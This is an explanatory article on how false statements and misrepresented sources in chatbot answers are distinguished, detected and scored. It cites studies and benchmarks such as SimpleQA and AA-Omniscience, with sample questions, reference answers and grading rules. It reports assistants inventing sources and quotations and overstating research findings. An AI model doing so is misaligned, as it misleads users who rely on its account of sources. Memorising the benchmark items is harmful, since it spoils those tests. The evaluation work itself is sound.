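# Factual errors and misrepresented sources in AI answers: how they are told apart, detected and counted

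## The difference between a false statement and a misreported source

Language models, which write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and the summaries that now appear above many search results, sometimes make mistakes. A factual error is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong date or an event that never took place, regardless of what any source contains. A source misrepresentation attributes to a source something that is not in it, or distorts what is in it. An answer can contain either kind of mistake or both.

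Many chatbots search the web or read a file the user supplies before they answer. A reader can check such an answer both against the facts and against the source it relies on.

Checking an answer usually begins with splitting it into claims. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own, so "the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay" contains two. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier trained for the task or another language model, then compares each claim with a source. The claim is supported if the source backs it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unsupported if the source does neither. These verdicts describe only how the claim relates to the source, so a supported claim can be false and an unsupported one can be true.

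### One bridge, several answers

The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Suppose a magazine article wrongly says it opened in 1936, and a user gives the article to a chatbot and asks when the bridge opened.

If the chatbot replies "according to the article, 1936", its reply is true as a statement about the article, but the date is false. A grader who treats the date as a separate claim will mark it false. Whether that is fair depends on what the user wanted. The reply is wrong if the user asked about the bridge, but right if they asked what the article said.

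"According to the article, 1937" gives the bridge's true opening date but misreports the article, which has the date wrong. This doesn't matter to a user who only needs the date, but it does matter to one who wants to cite or proofread the article, because the reply hides the article's mistake. "According to the article, 1935" is wrong about both the bridge and the article. If the article had given the correct date, "according to the article, 1937" would have been right about both. If the article had given no opening date, the same reply would still have the right date for the bridge, but the article wouldn't support it.

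| Date in the article | Answer | Is the date true? | Verdict against the article | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 (wrong) | "According to the article, 1936" | Yes for the article, no for the bridge | Supported | Factual error |
| 1936 (wrong) | "According to the article, 1937" | Yes | Contradicted | Source misrepresentation |
| 1936 (wrong) | "According to the article, 1935" | No | Contradicted | Both |
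| 1937 (right) | "According to the article, 1937" | Yes | Supported | None |
| None | "According to the article, 1937" | Yes | Unsupported | Source misrepresentation |

The words "according to the article, 1937" appear three times in the table with three different verdicts, and a reader has to open the article to tell the cases apart.

Real AI answers do use false sources. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The case resembles the first row of the table, but not perfectly, because an answer that repeats a joke without saying it is a joke arguably misrepresents the source as well.

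A plausible mechanism for the second row is that knowledge stored in a model's parameters during training can override the text it is given. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, illustrate this with a text about the Paris 2024 Olympics, where the model leans towards "Tokyo" because of its training. In that example the stored knowledge is out of date and the text is right, while in the bridge example the stored knowledge is right and the text is wrong. A model that follows its stored knowledge misreports the document in both cases, but its answer is also false only when that knowledge is wrong.

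### How researchers came to name the two failures

Most of the research literature calls both failures hallucination, a term whose meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the sentence the system was supposed to translate. Translations were judged against the source sentence, whether or not they happened to be true.

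In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues checked summaries both for support in the source article and for truth. Trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four from computer systems and one from the BBC's own journalists. They marked every part of a summary that the article did not support and sorted these parts into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the article. One article, about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, mentioned Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, and one system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article. One summary of the same article called Goldsmith "Nigel", which was false. Another said the election was in 2016, which was true, although the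 article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions factual hallucinations, whereas "factuality hallucination" now generally means a falsehood.

The journalists' own summaries contained many such additions, because reporters add what they know. Maynez and colleagues considered added background acceptable if it is true, but noted that the field had no consensus on this. Whether it is acceptable also depends on what the summary is for. A reader of sports news may welcome the background, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract probably will not.

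Later writers defined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations more strictly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) treats an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic one as content that a reader cannot verify from the source. Under these definitions, the terms correspond to the verdicts "contradicted" and "unsupported". Maynez and colleagues originally used the terms more loosely. They also classed "former London mayoral candidate", said of Goldsmith, as intrinsic because the article did not confirm it.

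Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, check a statement only against its source. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage P with it and an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". With the faulty bridge article as P, the date 1936 passes and the date 1937 fails. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether s is true. They assume that the source is a reference and leave its quality to other measures.

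Their examples also show that a source can support a statement without containing it word for word. One paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that paragraph because a reader can do the subtraction. Before judging "He was 25 years old" on its own, a grader has to work out from the conversation who "he" is and at what moment. A harder example involves the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes. Two careful graders could disagree about whether a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy is attributable to a text that lists only those figures, since the sum is right but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy.

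Terms that define errors only by comparison with a source became awkward with chatbots, which answer many questions without being given a document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or invent them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. This is close to the distinction between factual errors and misrepresented sources, but the survey also counts the user's instructions as part of what the model must be faithful to. Under this definition, a model that fails to translate a sentence when told to also commits a faithfulness hallucination.

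*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) uses the label "faithfulness hallucination" for errors that involve no source. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers, and has 827 questions in Arabic. The models receive each question without any accompanying document, and annotators apply the label when an answer misinterprets the question. Alansari and Luqman found this fault in under 1 per cent of GPT-5's answers, but that figure does not measure how well GPT-5 would summarise an article.

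The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed at least as much. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they separate hallucination from factuality. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer was false by late 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. If a supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars and the model reports that the document places them in Paris, the answer is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris. The definition of extrinsic hallucination is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most developers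 include, and ask about things that do not exist. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, describes extrinsic hallucinations as information that known facts do not support. This is nearly the opposite of Bang and colleagues' approach, which tries to keep world facts out of the definition.

The word "faithful" also has more than one meaning. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model expresses its uncertainty faithfully when the confidence in its wording matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether its answer is true or matches a source document.

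To end the confusion, Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" should state the standard they are applying. Their definition requires a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth for the task, and a conflict policy, which is a rule for which source to follow when two disagree. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is judged false. This works for the bridge example, where 1937 is the hallucination if the article is the reference world, and 1936 is the hallucination if the historical record is. But if a summary adds a date that the article lacks, Maynez and colleagues would still call it an extrinsic hallucination, while Liu and colleagues would mark the date unknown and not count it as a hallucination. A percentage of "hallucinated" answers is therefore hard to interpret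 without knowing which definition was used.

### Different evidence, different scores

A grader needs the source to detect a misrepresentation of it, ideally in the same version that the model read. The grader doesn't need to know the subject, since someone who has never heard of the Golden Gate Bridge can see that 1937 is not the date in the article. Detecting a factual error requires evidence from elsewhere, because the error may have come from the article.

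Maynez and colleagues organised their study around this distinction. Annotators judged faithfulness by comparing each summary with its article, and for truth they could also consult Wikipedia and Google Search. But the two standards still overlapped, because the instructions for the truth test told annotators to mark a summary as not factual if it contradicted the article. Under that rule, they would have marked the correct date, 1937, as an error. The rule does little harm when the articles are reliable, as BBC articles mostly are, but it would matter a great deal for a system that draws on any page it finds on the web.

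An automatic check in the same study gave a similar result. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether one text follows from another, is neutral towards it or contradicts it, which are in effect the three verdicts. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness but only at 0.26 with their judgements of truth, so comparing a text with a document is a poor way to find out whether the text is true.

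A remedy for misreported sources can also lead to false statements. Zhang and colleagues' method makes a model more likely to choose words that occur in the supplied text. That should help when the document is accurate, but with the faulty bridge article it would push the model towards the wrong year, 1936.

Models also differ in which standard they meet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, scored models separately on whether their long answers stick to a supplied document and on whether they can recall facts without a document or search tool. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 per cent with a document and 57.1 per cent from memory. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same company, scored 58.3 per cent with a document and 16.0 per cent from memory. Choosing between these two models on one test alone would mean picking the worse one for the other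 task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did comparatively well on both.

The reversal between o3 and GPT-5 mini is far larger than the margins of error of one to three points. It is better evidence than the gap between any one model's two scores, because the tests use different questions and Cheng and colleagues chose hard ones for the memory test. The memory score also counts only correct answers, so an answer of "I don't know" scores the same as an invented date. GPT-5 mini's score of 16.0 therefore does not mean that the other 84 per cent of its answers were false.

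## Ways an answer can distort a source

An answer can misrepresent a source by inventing it, by changing its words or by leaving part of it out, and a grader needs different evidence to catch each. In June and July 2025, staff at 22 public service broadcasters put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the more than 3,000 answers they reviewed. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), sorts the problems into 38 categories, with real examples of each. Some categories have little to do with sources, such as replying in Bulgarian to a question in Ukrainian. The rest cover eight main kinds of distortion.

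### Eight kinds of distortion

The crudest distortion is an invented source. Gemini gave links to articles from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed. A dead link doesn't prove invention, because publishers also move and delete pages, so the grader needs the publisher's records. The online team at RTP, the Portuguese broadcaster, confirmed that articles ChatGPT had linked to did not exist.

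An answer can also credit a real source with somebody else's content. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with the analysis that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. To catch this kind of error, a grader has to check who made the statement as well as whether it appears in the source. This takes more work when an answer names an organisation without linking to it. Gemini credited several statements about the fires to CBC News in Canada, but none of its five links led to CBC. CBC's reviewers searched their own coverage and found nothing similar outside interviews with experts.

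Words in quotation marks should be exactly what the speaker said. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as saying "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The toolkit separates altered quotations like this one from invented ones. For example, Gemini described Viktor Orbán, in quotation marks, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that is not in the source it cited. A text search of the cited article will flag both kinds, but telling them apart takes a wider search, because the speaker may have used the words somewhere else.

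A changed date is usually easy to check against the source. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) reports that Claude dated his 2018 paper to 2019. Numbers can be harder to check, because an answer can copy a number correctly but change what it counts. ChatGPT wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", but seven was the figure for the UK alone. A grader who only looked for a seven in the source would miss the error.

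To catch an added claim, the grader has to read the whole source and confirm that the claim isn't there. ChatGPT wrote that Janne Toivonen, a reporter for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, had described Orbán as weakening the independence of the judiciary, but Toivonen's article doesn't discuss that. In another case, Perplexity treated a lack of coverage as a denial. It found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, then concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not.

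An answer can also make a finding broader or more certain than the source allows. Czech law neither permits nor prohibits surrogacy, but Perplexity presented this gap as a complete ban. The bird flu answer applied a British figure to a whole continent. To detect these errors, the grader has to compare the limits on each statement in the source and the answer, such as the place, the period, the people covered and the degree of certainty.

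Omitted context can mislead even when every word in the answer is accurate. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, but left out that, according to its source, only 29 of those events had enough data to judge. The answer implies a share of 11 per cent, but the share among events that could be judged was 86 per cent. Other omissions are unrelated to the cited source. Copilot described the recovery of the *Bayesian*, a yacht that sank off Sicily, without mentioning that a diver's death had delayed the work. A grader has to be familiar with the news story to notice this omission.

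The last kind of distortion is presenting opinion as fact. Copilot stated that membership of NATO provides the best security guarantees in modern history. This was the opinion of Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician, in an interview, but Copilot didn't name him. Because the claim does appear in the source, a checker has to notice that the source is an interview to detect the error.

### Overlaps and judgement calls

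Yezza and colleagues point out that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and several of their examples would fit equally well in another category. They file the Toivonen answer under "Key claims are not sourced", although ChatGPT cited an article for the claim. The article didn't contain the claim, an error that has its own category. They file ChatGPT's link to a non-existent Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040 under fabricated facts because it implied a policy that does not exist, but it is also an invented link. A count of errors by category therefore depends partly on how the reviewers classified them.

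The category for out-of-date information includes both factual errors and misrepresented sources. Relying on a 2023 CBC article, Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot reported the article accurately, so this was only a factual error. In May 2025, after Pope Francis had died, ChatGPT called him the current pope and cited a page that had the correct information. That answer was false and misrepresented its source.

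Reviewers can check some categories with little more than a lookup, such as whether a link works or a quotation matches. Other categories require judgement. An omission counts only if the missing detail is significant, and the toolkit calls the choice of which publishers have inadequate editorial control "inherently a question of judgement". Reviewers can also disagree about whether an answer is faithful to its source. ChatGPT wrote that Jordan Bardella, a possible candidate for the French presidency, lacked "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The reviewer from RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster, considered this a very relevant nuance, but I expect other careful reviewers would let it pass.

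### A study of poems that became a study of memory

When Illingworth asked Claude to summarise his misdated paper in April 2026, Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent, a more serious error than the wrong date. For the study, he and Kirsten Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for asylum seekers and refugees. They analysed the poems participants wrote about environmental change to learn what the participants knew and thought about it.

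The summary claims that the paper dates from 2019, that it found poetry improves memory, and that the improvement was 27 per cent. The first claim contradicts the paper. The other two are unsupported, because Illingworth and Jack did not study memory and the figure appears nowhere in their work. Claude added the memory finding rather than exaggerating a real one, since the paper contains no weaker result about memory. In the toolkit's terms, all three claims lack fidelity to the source.

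Whether the memory claim is also a factual error depends on other research. Another study may have found a gain of 27 per cent, in which case Claude credited Illingworth with someone else's result. Otherwise, Claude made the number up.

Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper's text or only its title. The verdicts are the same either way, but the cause of the error depends on which he gave. Claude either misreported a text it had been given or, if it had only the title, may have drawn the details from its training. Illingworth caught the error because he had written the paper, but he reckons that anyone can open a source and check a figure in about two minutes.

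In his own use of AI, Illingworth now sees fewer fabrications and more overclaiming, where the summary of a real source claims more than the source does. This is one user's impression, but researchers have measured a similar problem.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals. The other 600 covered 100 full medical articles.

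Two experts coded the conclusions of each text as restricted or generalised. They coded a conclusion as generalised if it made a generic statement, used the present tense or recommended an action. A generic statement describes a whole category without saying how many of its members are meant, as in "parental warmth is protective". The present tense extends a result beyond the people in the study. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and agreed closely with the first two (kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95).

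For example, an abstract on the diabetes drug dulaglutide reported that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's answer omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Most models produced many more in their summaries, as the table shows. Peters and Chin-Yee tried a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies, but some models received only the plain request.

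| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

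*Share of summaries of medical abstracts with a generalised conclusion. The share among the abstracts themselves was 20%.*

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The size of the effect is uncertain, and its p-value of 0.02 only just met the study's threshold of 0.025. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something find it harder to avoid, but they did not test this. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was set to zero rather than 0.7.

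For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also used expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to do worse, but with the plain request ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both generalised less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. They also found no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts, and a sample of 100 may be too small to show whether the two differ.

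Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary's conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense makes this an overgeneralisation, as it does in the dulaglutide summary, but the coffee summary is far less likely to mislead a doctor. Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether such a change is a mistake depends on what the summary is for, and the same is true of background that a summary adds. Peters and Chin-Yee's percentages therefore include harmless rewording and are not rates of misleading summaries.

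Newer models have since replaced all ten, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on the newer ones. The closest study, by Isch, Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, is about causal claims. According to Silicon Canals, a news site that reported on their August 2026 paper, they had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarise 100 social science articles each. The articles relied on data from a single point in time, which can show that two things are correlated but not, by itself, that one causes the other. When the researchers asked for plain language or for the real-world significance of the findings, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did.

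A request for caution had the opposite effect to Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy, reducing causal language in every model but GPT-4.1, to an average of 5 per cent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and counted different things. An instruction to be cautious may also be easier for a model to follow than a general one to avoid mistakes.

A summary that matches the abstract can still overstate the study. Thelwall (*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, 2026) used a language model to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. A grader who has only the abstract would miss this overstatement.

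### Why checking each sentence is not enough

Checking each sentence of an answer against the source cannot reveal an omission, because the missing detail is not in the answer. Every number in ChatGPT's sentence about extreme weather, for example, was in the source. To find an omission, a grader has to start from the source, look for details the answer left out, and decide which of them matter.

An answer can omit information from a source without misstating any of it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, but both omitted information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted more than any other model tested.

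Graders can miss overgeneralisation because the source usually supports part of the sentence. A grader who checks only for some support will accept it. The dulaglutide abstract, for example, does report a benefit. A stricter grader would check whether the source supports the whole sentence, including everyone and every situation it covers.

Even that can fail when a conclusion draws on several documents. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied long reports by AI systems that search for and combine many sources. They call a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One report stated that three techniques together would keep very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computation in some settings, but no source had tested all three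 together.

To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues used one program to search all the documents a report cited for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another to look for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On the largest of their four question sets, 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, which they regard as material smoothing, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator who checked 73 conclusions confirmed only 62 per cent of those the language model had scored 3 or more.

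This may happen partly because the systems read little of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced the share much less.

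Language models may also be poor judges of this fault. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated generic scientific statements more highly than lay people or experts did. If that carries over to grading, a model checking a summary could accept broad wording that another model introduced.

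## Grading short answers against a reference answer

The simplest way to count factual errors is to ask questions that have one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The people who build the test record the correct answer to each question in advance as the reference answer. A grader marks the model's response correct if it matches the reference answer, incorrect if it conflicts with it, and not attempted if the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. The model answers without a document or a search tool, so this closed-book test can detect false statements but not misrepresented sources.

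### How SimpleQA works

The standard test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the test's 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not allowed, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right. The annotator had to ask which city or which company. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

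SimpleQA measures error rates on questions that OpenAI chose because they produce errors. While writing each question, annotators saw four responses from OpenAI's models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong.

ChatGPT grades the answers using written instructions and examples. For the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is graded "incorrect". An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also "incorrect", because a false statement counts against the model even when it is hedged. A response that tells the user to look the match up is "not attempted". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader on two.

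To estimate how many of the questions were faulty, a third annotator was asked to answer 1,000 of them. ChatGPT marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of these were ChatGPT's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions, which suggests that about 3 per cent of the questions are faulty. For example, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years.

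In the first results, the number of wrong answers depended heavily on how often a model abstained. GPT-4o answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly and 61 per cent incorrectly, and left 1 per cent unanswered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29 per cent correctly and 36 per cent incorrectly, and left 35 per cent unanswered. For every hundred questions, GPT-4o gave about 9 more correct answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also about 25 more incorrect ones.

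### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found more wrong with the questions than the 3 per cent suggests. They counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Almost a third of all the questions asked for a date, so a model that is weak on dates would look worse than it is. Some reference answers were wrong. They cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps.

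| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keeping one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Dropping near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Dropping pages whose publishers restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Dropping ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Dropping the easiest questions | 1,000 |

Most of these cuts have nothing to do with wrong answers. But Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, or 12 per cent, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. That is four times the fault rate that Wei and colleagues estimated, probably because several of the earlier steps had selected the hardest questions by favouring those that three leading models all got wrong. Good models will all "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also selects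 faulty questions. The same risk applies to every test filtered this way.

Haas and colleagues also changed how numbers are graded. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so the grader rejected an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers when the reference answer was 8,282. Under the new reference answer, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. Small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, must still match exactly. The original grader marked a response incorrect if it listed several possible answers without choosing one, while the new grader marks it not attempted. If the response favours one answer, the grader judges that answer.

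Both versions rank models by F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score barely changed, from 55.1 on the old set to 55.6 on the new one. Cleaning the set made it easier and dropping the easy questions made it harder again, so the similar scores don't show that the faults were harmless.

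| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |

*Selected results on SimpleQA Verified, 2025. The incorrect share is the attempted share minus the correct share.*

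The table helps to explain the wide gap between o3 and GPT-5 mini on the FACTS suite's recall test. Cheng and colleagues built that test from questions that many users had shown interest in. Wikipedia had to support every answer, since models have probably been trained on it. The answers also had to be facts that don't change over time, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Both models' shares of correct answers on SimpleQA Verified are close to their FACTS scores, but the table also separates the remaining questions into false answers and unanswered questions. GPT-5 mini left most of the rest unanswered and gave about half as many false answers as o3.

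### AA-Omniscience and the meaning of 86 per cent

SimpleQA asks mostly about trivia. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wanted *AA-Omniscience* to be closer to professional work. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the vague ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions worded by GPT-5 might suit models from the same family.

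The model's instructions include a warning that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer. The grader, another language model, has a fourth label, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8, so 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions, the three main measures are:

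- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *w* + *p* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *w* / (*w* + *p* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / (*c* + *w* + *p* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It measures how often the model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 570 | 450 |
| Wrong | 370 | 198 |
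| Abstentions | 60 | 352 |
| Accuracy | 57% | 45% |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses | 37% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 39% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 36% |
| Net score | 20 | 25 |

Model A's hallucination rate is 370 divided by 430, or 86 per cent, but only 37 per cent of its answers are false. A reader who mistakes the 86 per cent for the share of false answers more than doubles the true figure. The example is realistic, since Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as the most accurate model on the test, with 57 per cent accuracy. Even the 37 per cent applies only to questions this difficult, and most people ask chatbots easier ones.

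The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the 60 questions it had declined, it would have 630 correct answers and the same 370 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would rise from 86 to 100 per cent, because it would have given a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right. Its net score would rise from 20 to 26.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, however many there are. Jackson and colleagues point out a related weakness in the net score. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Only three scored above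 0, and the highest score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus.

### Scores on the October 2026 version

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the top three models on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate. Because the three measures are calculated from the same four counts, readers can use the published figures to calculate or set bounds on some of the unpublished ones.

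| Model and reasoning setting | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | about 59%* | about 5%* | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 48 | at most 66%* | at most 18%* | at most 53%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | about 22%* | about 69%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 46* | at most 48%* | at most 4%* | 4% |

*Figures with an asterisk follow from the published ones by arithmetic. They assume the original formulas and can be off by a few points because of rounding.*

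Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives roughly four times as many false answers. Argon almost never gives a false answer, but it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. Which model is most reliable depends on whether the user would rather have a wrong answer or none.

These scores are not comparable with those from version 1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

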